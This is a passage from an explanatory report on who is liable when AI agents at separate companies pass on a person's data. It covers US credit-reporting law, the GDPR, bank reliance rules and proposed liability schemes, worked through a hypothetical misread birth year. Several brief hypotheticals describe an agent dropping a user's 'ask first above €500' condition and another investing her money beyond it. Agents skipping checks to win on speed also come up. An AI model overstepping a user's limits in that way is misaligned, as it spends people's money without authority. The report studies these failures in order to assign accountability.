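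It is generally illegal for businesses to deal with people on the list, and TransUnion sold these alerts to help them avoid doing so. Its software compared only first and last names. The company had already lost a lawsuit over this. Sandra Jean Cortez, born in 1944, sued in 2005 because TransUnion had matched her with Sandra Cortes Quintero, born in 1971. The jury added a handwritten note to its verdict urging the company to revamp its practices. TransUnion then required first and last names to match exactly and began calling people "potential" matches, but it still did not compare birth dates.

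Ramirez sued for himself and others with the same alert, a class of 8,185 people. A jury awarded each of them $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive damages, more than $60 million in all, which an appeals court cut to about $40 million. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court reversed that judgment 5–4. TransUnion had sent reports with the alert to outside businesses for 1,853 of the class during the seven months at issue. Only those 1,853 could claim damages in federal court for its careless procedures.

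The Court made this distinction because the Constitution limits federal courts to real disputes. A person must have suffered a concrete harm to sue, and Congress cannot create one merely by giving people a right to sue. To decide whether an intangible harm is concrete, the Court asks whether it closely resembles a wrong that American courts have traditionally recognised. The closest match here was defamation, which requires somebody to communicate the damaging statement to a third party. An alert that stayed in TransUnion's database did not meet that requirement, just as an insulting letter left in its author's desk drawer would not.

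TransUnion argued that "potential match" was literally true. The Court answered that being labelled a potential terrorist does much the same harm as being labelled a terrorist. For the same reason, marking Amara's details "unverified" may protect Deployer B less than it expects.

The class also complained about how TransUnion had answered class members' requests for their files. It had sent Ramirez a copy that omitted the alert, and then a separate letter about the alert that omitted the summary of his rights. The Court held that only Ramirez could sue over this, because there was no evidence that any other class member had even opened the letters or would have tried to correct the file. This makes the right to notice harder to enforce, because a person has to prove what she would have done with information she did not properly receive.

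Justice Kagan, dissenting, asked why it was speculative that a company in the business of selling credit reports would sell one. Her argument has some force because TransUnion sent out reports for 23 per cent of the class in seven months, and the plaintiffs' claims covered 46 months. The majority called a version of this argument serious, but said the plaintiffs should have proved that the reports were sent.

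If Amara lived in the United States, she could not sue in federal court for damages merely because deployer A held the wrong year of birth for her. A handoff to another agent would only partly help her case, because a false year of birth damages nobody's reputation. She would probably need to show some other harm, such as a loan at a higher rate. Claims can be large when errors reach lenders. According to Law360's *Equifax Agrees To $100M Deal To End Credit Score Error Suit*, a three-week coding error in 2022 caused Equifax to report wrong credit scores to lenders, and the company agreed to pay $100 million to the people affected.

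One footnote could make it harder for people in Amara's position to sue. The plaintiffs had argued that TransUnion published the alerts to its own staff and to the firms that printed its letters. The Court said they had raised this argument too late, and added that defamation generally requires evidence that a document was "actually read and not merely processed". It did not ask whether a person at each business had read the 1,853 reports, so the remark may have little effect on disclosures outside a company. Still, if deployer C's agent rejects Amara and no employee sees her record, a defendant could argue that nobody read it. If courts accepted that argument, fully automated chains would be the hardest to sue over.

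People may be able to avoid the ruling by suing in state court, since the constitutional limit binds only federal courts. Justice Thomas noted in his dissent that TransUnion might regret its victory for this reason. *California Courts of Appeal Split on Standing Requirement* (Fliegel and Simons, 2026) reports that one California appeal court has ruled that people suing under the FCRA in state court need no concrete injury, and that the state's appeal courts now disagree on this point.

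### What the GDPR requires of every company in the chain

The FCRA's main protections depend on a company counting as a consumer reporting agency. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no such threshold. It applies to nearly every organisation that handles personal data, and the United Kingdom has kept its own version. Each deployer that acts as a data controller owes Amara these duties directly:

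- **Accuracy (Article 5).** It must take every reasonable step to correct or erase wrong data without delay, in view of what it uses the data for. A wrong year matters little to a newsletter and a great deal to an account application.
- **No more data than needed (Article 5).** It may hold only what is adequate, relevant and necessary for its purpose. If C needs to know that Amara is over 18, it may have no reason to ask for her income.
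- **Notice of the source (Article 14).** A company that got her details from someone else must tell her so, and name the source, normally within a month.
- **Correction (Article 16).** She can have wrong data corrected, and she can ask the company to restrict its use of the data while it checks.
- **Passing corrections on (Article 19).** A company that corrects data must tell every recipient it gave the data to, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. It must also tell her who they are if she asks.

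Article 19 goes further than the American rule because it applies even if Amara does not ask. If deployer A corrects the year, it must tell deployer B, and once B corrects its own copy, it must tell C. But each deployer has to tell only those it sent the data to. Suppose Amara first discovers the error at C, after a refusal. C must correct its copy, but Article 19 does not oblige it to tell B or A, which supplied the year. A could go on sending 1978 to everyone else. Amara should be able to use the notice of the source to trace the error from C to B and then to A.

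Article 19 also does not require C to reconsider a decision it made using the wrong year, so Amara might get a corrected record and still have no account. The GDPR's separate rule on automated decisions is more useful here. When a company makes a decision with legal or similarly significant effects purely by automated means, the person can generally ask for a human to review it and can contest it.

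### Several companies, one harm

Under Article 82 of the GDPR, anyone who suffers damage because a company broke the regulation has a right to compensation. Where several controllers are involved in the same processing and share responsibility for the damage, each is liable for the full amount. A controller that pays the full amount can then recover the others' shares from them.

Suppose the wrong year costs Amara €900 in extra interest at another lender. A had never tested its assistant on blurred scans, and C held a copy of her passport but did not compare it with the message. She could claim the whole €900 from C and leave C to pursue A. If A had gone out of business, C would bear that loss rather than Amara.

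The article also eases Amara's burden of proof. A controller escapes liability only by proving that it is "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage, so Amara doesn't have to identify the faulty agent from logs she has never seen. She must still show that she suffered damage and that a breach of the regulation caused it.

The rule on full liability covers controllers involved in "the same processing", so it is uncertain how far it reaches along a chain of agents. If three companies each collect, store and use a date for their own purposes, that might count as three separate acts of processing. Amara would then have to link each company's breach to her loss, and C could argue that it had handled the date properly in the form it received it. The outcome may depend on how closely the deployers jointly planned the exchange. Deployers that set up a shared application process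 would look much more like joint controllers than deployers whose agents happened to exchange messages.

European courts also require real harm, but their test differs from the American Court's. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a claim against Austria's postal service, which had used an algorithm to infer people's political leanings. The claimant was upset to learn that the service had linked him with a particular party, although it had not passed the inference on to anyone. The Court held that a breach alone does not entitle a person to compensation, but that the damage need not reach any minimum level of seriousness. He could therefore try to prove that the record had harmed him even though it never left the company, whereas the 6,332 Americans whose records were not shared either received nothing.

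### Keeping the passport and deleting it

The bank rules on reliance work only if the source keeps its evidence, generally for years. This is in tension with the GDPR, which requires companies to keep only the personal data they need, and only for as long as they need it.

For a bank, AML and data protection rules mostly do not conflict, because the GDPR permits processing that another law requires, and a customer cannot insist on the deletion of records that the bank must keep by law. Deployer A is in a harder position. No AML rule obliges it to keep Amara's passport scan, so once its assistant has read her date of birth, A may well conclude that it should delete the image, but then nobody can check the reading. If A instead keeps all its users' scans in case a bank asks, it creates a collection that would be very useful to identity thieves and that it has to justify to a data protection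 regulator. A signed credential that reveals only her date of birth would suit both sets of rules better, because nobody would have to keep the scan.

Correction creates a similar difficulty. If A overwrites 1978 with 1987, it destroys the evidence of what went wrong and reduces Amara's chance of compensation. But accuracy under the GDPR depends on the purpose for which data is kept. A log entry stating that the assistant read "1978" on a certain day is an accurate record of what the assistant did. A could therefore correct the live record and keep the old value in a log that its agents cannot use.

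AML law also limits what Amara can learn. National laws restrict her right of access so that a bank does not have to reveal a suspicion report. The EU regulation that applies from July 2027 will give her some remedy when checks are automated. Article 76 allows a bank to use AI in customer due diligence but requires meaningful human involvement in any decision to refuse or end a relationship, so an account-opening agent in the EU will not be able to turn Amara away by itself. She will also be able to get an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except in matters related to a suspicion report.

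### Profiles made by AI

Some suppliers pass on a judgement instead of a fact, as Amara's assistant did when it inferred that she was self-employed. If the judgement is a score, its maker can say that the user made the decision, and the user can say that it only followed the score.

The EU's Court of Justice largely closed that gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, so the bureau cannot leave the duties on automated decisions to the lender. In February 2025 the Court ruled on the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. It held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the assessment had used her data, and that giving her a formula would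 not be enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must submit the material to a court or regulator, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

American courts have not yet decided a similar dispute. Two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold in a California state court in January 2026. Fortune (2026) lists Microsoft and PayPal among the companies that use Eightfold's software to vet applicants. According to the complaint, Eightfold gathers material that applicants never submitted, including social media profiles, location data and online activity, and ranks applicants from 0 to 5 by "likelihood of success". Employers often reject low-scoring applicants before any person looks at their applications. According to Akin (2026), the profiles allegedly also include labels such as "team player" and "introvert".

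The suit alleges that Eightfold acts as a consumer reporting agency without giving applicants the notice, the copy of their report and the chance to correct errors that the FCRA requires. It does not allege that the scores are biased, as National Law Review's *AI Hiring Under Fire* (2026) points out. A wilful violation carries damages of $100 to $1,000 per person even without proof of loss, so the total could be large for Eightfold, whose data is said to cover more than a billion workers.

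In its motion to dismiss, filed in April, Eightfold argued that the FCRA does not cover software that analyses information consumers provide for employers' internal use, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). Much therefore depends on where the data comes from. Eightfold looks like a supplier of office software if it only sorts the applications an employer has received, but much more like the company with files on 45 million people if it adds facts from elsewhere and sells the result.

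The applicants can cite 2024 guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau for their view, but it carries much less weight now because the Bureau withdrew it in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. In it, the Bureau wrote that a company could be "assembling" or "evaluating" consumer information if it collected data to train an algorithm that scores workers for employers, or used data from sources other than the employer receiving the score. The court can still read the Act this way, but no current agency position supports that reading.

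The question was still open in October 2026, when *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) described the case as a test of the theory. The court may not reach it. Eightfold moved the suit to federal court (MLex, *Eightfold AI removes privacy case to federal court*, 2026), where the Ramirez ruling applies. If the applicants' harm is not concrete enough, the federal court would have to send the case back to the state court where it began, which makes it awkward for Eightfold to argue strongly that nobody was harmed.

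A ruling would also matter for chains of agents, because the Act defines an agency as a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information about consumers, for a fee, to supply reports to others. Deployer B comes closest to this definition, since it takes in facts about many applicants, may add some of its own, and earns money by passing them to lenders. Deployer A is less likely to qualify because it works for Amara and sends her details at her request. The Act also excludes a company's report of its own dealings with a consumer, and that exclusion might cover some of the information A holds.

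If Amara lived in the United States and neither company were an agency, she would have few rights. A lender that refuses her personal credit because of information from an outside source other than an agency must tell her the nature of that information if she asks in writing within 60 days, but that rule covers only credit. Deployer C could refuse her an ordinary deposit account because of a misread year in a message from the broker's agent, and the FCRA would not require it to tell her that the message existed.

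## Rules for handing over a person's facts, and who should answer for them

Credit reporting and data protection law give Amara rights after an error has affected her, while most of the bank rules on reliance are meant to stop the error earlier. Together they contain seven rules, each tested by real failures, that a deployer could adapt for handoffs.

| Rule | A failure that tested it | Counterpart for agents |
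|---|---|---|
| Use an eligible source | Solo, an authorised group, vouched for its own owner's company | Accept facts only from an identified deployer that can pay for its errors |
| Obtain the facts themselves | Mossack Fonseca could not name most of its companies' owners | Receive each fact with its date, origin and conditions |
| Be able to get the evidence | Bastion asked Solo for files and accepted clients without waiting | Hold risky actions until the evidence arrives |
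| Have the source keep the evidence | Mossack Fonseca suggested that an accountant backdate a missing paper | Keep signed credentials and linked logs |
| Limit chains of reliance | A European bank assured Deutsche Bank using Deutsche Bank's own answer | Go back to whoever saw the evidence |
| Judge the risk yourself | Sapien used certificates instead of risk assessments | Treat another agent's conclusions as opinions |
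| Correct errors | TransUnion lost a lawsuit over false name matches and still ignored birth dates | Send corrections to every recipient and redo the decisions |

### Sources that nobody supervises

A bank can rely on another bank partly because a supervisor inspects both. No regulator inspects how personal assistants collect facts, so deployer C has no list of acceptable sources to consult.

The industry has started with "know your agent" checks. According to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), platforms and security companies increasingly issue agent identifiers in their own formats, so C may have to handle several. *SoK* (2026), a review of blockchain payments between agents, warns that a system can authenticate a key or an account without identifying the principal responsible for the action.

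*Agent Reliability Profiles* treats reliability separately from identity and describes it in a profile that makes a limited claim about an agent's performance. For Amara's date of birth, a useful claim would be the share of passport photographs that A's assistant misreads. C would want someone other than A to have measured it.

*Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes certifying the companies that provide agents, and suggests that high-risk providers might first have to carry insurance or post a bond. Certification could expose careless sources, and a bond would help when a source cannot pay. Neither would have solved the problem with Solo, which was genuinely authorised and wanted its clients accepted.

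### Facts that disappear in a summary

Software agents can lose facts that one of them has already found. Li and Wang (2026) tested this in *Governance at the Boundary* with simulated customer checks at a retail bank. They gave the same cases to a single agent, to a line of three agents that each saw only the previous one's summary, and to a coordinator with specialised helpers.

With Qwen2.5-32B, a fairly small open model, the single agent made no handoffs and lost no facts. When a decisive fact had to pass through two handoffs, the line of three agents lost 9 of the 16 it found, and the coordinator's team lost 22 of 26. With GPT-4.1 mini, the two teams did much better, losing 1 of 30 and 1 of 18 respectively.

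In one case, the customer shared a name with a politically exposed person, someone whose public position obliges banks to check them more closely. The customer's date of birth and nationality showed that they were different people. The Qwen team with a coordinator found this evidence in 16 runs and dropped it in 14 of them, which led it to treat a harmless customer as a risk. In an opposite case, the team dropped evidence of a hidden owner in 8 of 10 runs, and nobody screened that owner.

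Neither model is current, and the agents completed only 8 of 596 cases fully within the bank's policy, so the experiment is better evidence of how facts get lost than of how often current agents would lose them. The experiment also matters for responsibility, because often one agent dropped the fact and a different agent broke the policy, and C's agent can't consider a condition it never received.

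Li and Wang suggest fixing in advance what a handoff must contain. For Amara's address, that could mean the address itself, the date she gave it and the document that supported it. C could refuse any handoff that arrived as free text. This would be stricter than the bank rule, which only requires C to obtain the necessary information. One reason for the stricter rule is that a language model may decide which parts of a person's file to leave out, which does not usually happen at banks.

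### Waiting for the evidence and keeping it

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), says that agents act too fast for ordinary oversight to stop every unauthorised action before it does harm. It recommends requiring human approval for irreversible steps such as payments.

C could apply the same distinction to evidence. If the law lets C finish verification later, its agent could rely on A's statement to open an empty account, because C can close the account. The agent would not grant the overdraft until it had seen the passport.

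Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to skip expensive checks so they can compete on speed or price, and they want checks to be compulsory for some tasks, including financial transactions. They also worry that careful handling could become a luxury, so they would guarantee every user a minimum level of reliability.

The banks' practice of keeping documents is harder to copy, because A has no legal duty to keep Amara's passport scan. A can more easily justify keeping a log, but an ordinary log may omit important information. Nian and colleagues describe one that records an agent's request for sensitive data but not that another agent had set the task.

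Hu and colleagues also want records to preserve what each party knew before the harm. For C, that includes any alert that the year looked wrong. This could tempt C to build an agent that raises no alerts, since a company that ignored a warning is easier to blame than one that never received any. Hu and colleagues try to prevent this by asking what a reasonably informed company in C's position should have foreseen.

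### Longer chains and wider permissions

British practice discourages chains of reliance, partly because a bank in the middle may have no documents to show. A credential signed by the state weakens that reason, because C can verify the signature no matter how many companies have forwarded the credential.

The length of the chain still matters for anything an agent rewrites. Tomašev and colleagues propose that when agents delegate tasks, each one check the work of the agent it hired, sign a report on it and forward that agent's own signed statement. If agents handled Amara's facts this way, C would be trusting the broker's ability to check A. Every signature could be valid even if they all depended on one misread scan, much as the European bank's assurance depended on one answer from Moscow.

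Amara's spending limit needs a different rule. Tomašev and colleagues would let an agent pass on only the part of its authority that the next task requires. IMDA recommends that authorisations generally not be transferable. The broker's agent broke both principles when it dropped "ask first above €500", because the limit permits more without that condition. If both versions of the limit are written in a structured format, ordinary software can compare them and reject the wider one without judging whether any fact about her is true.

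### Two companies with one model

The rule that each bank must judge risk for itself is based on the assumption that two firms will make separate judgements. If deployers A and C use the same language model, both may misread a document in the same way, and C may take the agreement as confirmation. Tomašev and colleagues call heavy dependence on a few models a "cognitive monoculture" and warn that it creates a single point of failure. C would learn more from a different kind of check, such as reading the passport's machine-readable line with ordinary software or asking Amara.

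IMDA describes how Bank of Singapore, a private bank owned by OCBC, leaves the final judgement to its staff. The bank's AI agents read tax filings, property papers and similar documents, then draft a memo on where a client's wealth came from. Staff review the work at critical points, including after the agents assess the financial documents, and the agents make no decisions about risk or accepting the client.

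Human review can become a formality, so IMDA also suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule an agent and how quickly they approve its work. Reviewers who never overrule an agent may have stopped reading its work, and Sapien, which accepted all 166 of Solo's clients, would have stood out on that measure.

### Corrections that reach the decision

Agents could handle corrections better than banks do. If every deployer records where it sent a fact, a correction can reach every recipient in seconds. But correcting Amara's birth year does not reopen an application that C has already refused. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes deciding in advance who can pause, revoke, dispute or put right an agent's action. For C, this would mean recording which decisions used Amara's date of birth, so that it could redo them.

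If agents accept corrections automatically, an impostor could use a single message to falsify Amara's address at every company that holds it. C should ask for at least as much evidence for a correction as for the original fact.

### Insure the user or stop and ask

Some errors will get through even with better handoffs, and someone has to answer for them. For long chains, Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", agreed points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further along the chain or stop and ask the user to renew its authority. Since software cannot be liable, the liability would have to fall on the agent's deployer.

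Before the assistant sent Amara's details to the broker, deployer A would therefore have to insure her against mistakes by B and C or ask her first. If A accepted the liability, Amara could claim from a company she already knows, without finding out which agent made the mistake. But A would be covering mistakes by companies it does not control. C decides for its own reasons whether to give her an account, so it is not A's subcontractor. A would probably charge for the cover, or ask her every time.

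Asking Amara would work well for some facts. She is the person most likely to notice a wrong year of birth, if the assistant shows her the details before sending them. But she can't judge whether the broker's agent is reliable. If her approval made her responsible for that risk, liability would move to the person who knows least about the chain. The firebreak proposal leaves open who is liable once she approves, but Tomašev and colleagues warn against putting people into a chain just to absorb blame. They also note that people who receive too many requests start approving them without thought.

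Elsewhere in the paper, liability follows contracts. If A hires B, B hires C, and C causes a loss, A claims from B and B claims from C. The hired agent also puts money in escrow. Whoever hired it can challenge the result within a set period by posting a matching sum, and a panel can settle the dispute. An error found after that period affects only the agent's reputation. This suits tasks whose results someone can check at once, but a wrong year of birth might go unnoticed in a file until long after the escrow money has been returned.

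### The receiver's freedom to refuse

The firebreak would make A, which sent the facts, liable to Amara. In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, Burgess (2026) instead holds the receiver responsible for what it accepts. The argument uses Promise Theory, which models independent agents by what each promises about its own behaviour. No agent can promise anything on another's behalf, and a receiver can always refuse an offer or look for a second source. Burgess concludes that an agent must reject a tool's results even if the tool lies about them.

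C would therefore answer for using the wrong year. That seems fair if C could easily have asked for the passport. It seems less fair if there was no sign of a problem in the message, because C's freedom to refuse a fact does not help it recognise a false one. In the experiments by Gong and colleagues, agents sometimes adopted a false draft even when they had the right evidence.

Burgess accepts that negligence by the sender or the receiver could shift the blame. By the same reasoning, the end user has final responsibility for choosing to use the chain. Taken literally, that would make Amara responsible for a misreading she never saw.

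### Responsibility in shares

Sun (2026), in *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)*, divides responsibility according to how much authority each agent passes on. Every transfer of authority has a degree α between 0 and 1. At 0, the receiving agent only makes a recommendation. At 1, it acts without review. In a chain of *k* agents, the weight of agent *j* is

w_j = α₁ × … × α_j × (1 − α_(j+1)),

and the weight of the last agent is the product of all the degrees. Each agent is thus responsible for the authority that reached it, minus the part it passed on.

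Suppose Amara gives her assistant a degree of 0.9, the assistant gives the broker's agent 0.8, and the broker's agent gives C's agent 0.5.

| Agent | Calculation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A's assistant | 0.9 × (1 − 0.8) | 0.18 |
| B's agent | 0.9 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) | 0.36 |
| C's agent | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 | 0.36 |

The weights add up to 0.9, although Sun states in a lemma that they always add up to 1. The proof mistakenly gives the sum as 1 after the terms cancel, when it should be α₁, the first degree. The lemma is therefore correct only if the first delegator hands over all its authority. Adding a share of 1 − α₁ for the first delegator fixes the lemma, but in this chain that delegator is Amara, who would bear the missing 0.1.

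Sun also derives a ceiling on any one agent's weight, 1 − (1 − ᾱ)^*k*, where ᾱ is the largest degree in the chain. Here the ceiling is 1 − 0.1³, or 0.999, which rules out almost nothing. The formula already implies a tighter limit of 0.9, the first degree.

A more serious problem is that the weights don't depend on who had reason to doubt the fact. The assistant misread the year, yet its weight is half that of the broker's agent, which only forwarded the error. C's weight is 0.36 whether it held a copy of the passport or had only the message. Sun offers the weights as a basis for audits and a step towards liability rules, and has so far published a plan for experiments on the framework but no results.

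Hu and colleagues come closer to measuring fault. They make a party's share proportional to how much its decisions raised the chance of harm, and count only parties that could reasonably have foreseen the harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that the harm was certain given what happened, but that its chance would have been zero if A had read the year correctly and 20 per cent if C had compared the year with the passport. A's contribution is then 1 and C's is 0.8. B's is zero if it had no document to check the year against.

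If A and C should both have foreseen misread dates, A's share is 1 ÷ 1.8, about 56 per cent, and C's is about 44 per cent. This assumes that no responsibility falls on institutions, such as regulators, that could have closed the gap but did not. Somebody would also have to estimate what would have happened if C had checked, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe these contributions directly.

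*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests a way around such calculations. It points out that company law holds a firm liable as one legal entity instead of dividing the blame among its employees. The same approach works for several agents that all belong to C, but not for Amara's whole chain, because A, B and C are separate companies with separate assets.

### What a check is worth, and to whom

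Money gives some guidance on which liability rule would lead someone to check. Suppose 2 per cent of the facts C receives are wrong and each uncaught error causes a loss of €5,000. C can make a check that costs €10 and catches 80 per cent of the errors. These figures, and the variations below, are invented. The average saving per handoff is

0.02 × 0.80 × €5,000 = €80.

The check costs €10 and saves €80, so it is worth making for the group as a whole. But C saves only its own share of the €80, so it has a financial reason to check only if it bears more than an eighth of the loss.

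| Situation | Average saving to C per check | Cost | Does checking pay for C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C bears the whole loss | €80 | €10 | Yes |
| C bears a tenth | €8 | €10 | No |
| C is liable for everything but can pay only €500 | €8 | €10 | No |
| C bears the whole loss, but a shared model cuts the catch rate to 10 per cent | €10 | €10 | It breaks even |
| C bears 1 per cent, and software makes the check for 5 cents | €0.80 | €0.05 | Yes |

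A deployer that cannot pay behaves much like one that is not liable. A bond helps by putting money at risk beforehand. On these figures, C would need to risk losing more than €625 per error, and one bond might have to cover many errors at once if a faulty update misread thousands of dates. Insurance would compensate Amara, but it would not make C more careful unless the insurer charged more for a poor record or for skipping checks.

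The choice of liability rule matters less for facts that software can verify cheaply. At 5 cents a check, C has a reason to check even if it bears only 1/1,600 of the loss. This doesn't apply to the spending limit if checking it means interrupting Amara.

When two companies could each check a fact, splitting the loss evenly can discourage a worthwhile check. Suppose A can reread the scan for €2, which also catches 80 per cent of errors. Only 0.4 per cent of the facts reaching C are then wrong. If the two checks fail independently, C's €10 check still prevents €16 in losses. But if C bears half the loss, the check saves it only €8, so it does not check. C would have to bear more than five-eighths of the loss for the check to save it money. A rule that increased C's share when it skipped a reasonable check would avoid this problem better than a fixed split.

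### The case for each answer

C, the relying deployer, is the strongest candidate for the company Amara can turn to first, because it decided whether to accept the fact, knew what it would use it for, and refused her. English law already works this way for some important duties. Shoosmiths reports an example from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's final statement in which a hospital trust can stay liable when an AI tool it bought causes harm, though it may seek a contribution from the developer. IMDA also holds organisations that deploy agents accountable for what their agents do, and advises them to settle each party's obligations by contract.

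The main drawback is that C might repeat every check or turn away customers who apply through agents. It would also answer for facts that other agents lost before the message reached it. Liability did little to make the Solo brokers careful. A prompt claim from Amara might worry C more than a distant fine worried the brokers, but only if she can find out what happened.

There is a good economic argument for holding the supplying deployer responsible instead. A had access to Amara and her passport, and reading the passport carefully once protects every later recipient. *Delegation Rights* favours placing responsibility on whoever can best prevent, monitor or control the risk. But A may not know whether the date will be used in a newsletter or a loan application, so it could face claims far larger than anything it earned from the handoff.

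English law on careless statements limits such claims. According to CMS's *UKJT consultation*, which describes the Taskforce's draft, liability depends on whether someone assumed responsibility for the statement and whether the other party reasonably relied on it. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) adds that the statement must be attributable to a legal person. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) explains that this can happen when a person or company adopts, authorises or holds out the AI's output as its own. A list of details that A's assistant sent without comment might not be enough. This kind of claim would also suit C better than Amara, because C relied on the list.

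Making both companies liable for the whole loss, as data protection law sometimes does, protects the harmed person best, because she can still recover if one of them has gone out of business. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) reports that the Taskforce considered "material contribution", which can apply when several wrongdoers add to one harm. Full liability for both creates a second dispute over how the companies divide the bill, and a solvent, fairly careful company may have to pay for a careless one that has no money.

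Conditional release would excuse C if it had taken specified steps, so its effect depends on what those steps are. If C must compare the date with the passport, it will do so, because checking costs €10 and not checking carries an expected loss of €100. If an annual certificate from A is enough, C will collect the certificate and not check the date. The stricter version suits software, because C's agent can record each comparison as it makes it.

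But even under the stricter version, on the figures above, 4 facts in 1,000 would still be wrong after C's check, an average loss of €20 per handoff. With C excused, that loss falls on Amara unless A or an insurer pays. Ordinary English law has a similar gap because, according to SCL, it generally imposes no liability without fault.

### Amara's €900 under each rule

Suppose the assistant read 1987 as 1978, the broker's agent forwarded it, and C refused Amara without asking for the passport it was entitled to see. She borrowed elsewhere, paid €900 more in interest, and can prove that the wrong year caused the refusal. The table shows who would bear the €900 if the law adopted each rule. Unless a row says otherwise, it leaves out any later claims between the companies.

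| Rule | A | B | C | Amara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relying deployer answers | – | – | €900 | – |
| Supplying deployer answers, meaning the one that introduced the error | €900 | – | – | – |
| Both answer, then divide the bill by Hu and colleagues' method | €500 | – | €400 | – |
| Conditional release, and C made no check | – | – | €900 | – |
| Conditional release, C checked and missed it, and A was careless | €900 | – | – | – |
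| Liability firebreak, and A accepted the risk | €900 | – | – | – |
| Sun's weights, with the first delegator's share added | €162 | €324 | €324 | €90 |

Sun's weights give the oddest result, because the broker pays twice as much as the company whose assistant misread the passport, and the victim pays €90. The other rules differ most if A is insolvent. Amara would then still recover €900 if C is liable, alone or with A, but nothing if only A is liable, or if C earned its release and A had no insurance or bond.

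For the error in the year of birth, C should probably pay Amara and then recover what it can from A. C could have found the error by looking at one document, and it can pursue A more easily than she can. If C had checked properly and missed a subtle error, it might be fair to reduce its share, provided that somebody solvent covered the rest.

The shortened spending limit is a harder case. Suppose C's agent puts €1,500 of Amara's money into a fund without asking her, because the broker's agent had dropped "ask first above €500". If the fund then loses €900, a rule that holds the relying deployer responsible would make C liable for breaking a condition it never saw. B introduced the error and should bear most of the cost in the end. But if agents normally had to pass on the signed mandate, C would also be at fault for accepting a limit without it.

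If the error is an old address that A supplied correctly three years ago, a rule that blames whoever introduced the error may leave nobody responsible. But if the address came without a date, C could at least have noticed that and asked Amara where she lives now, which would have been much less trouble for her than the refusal.
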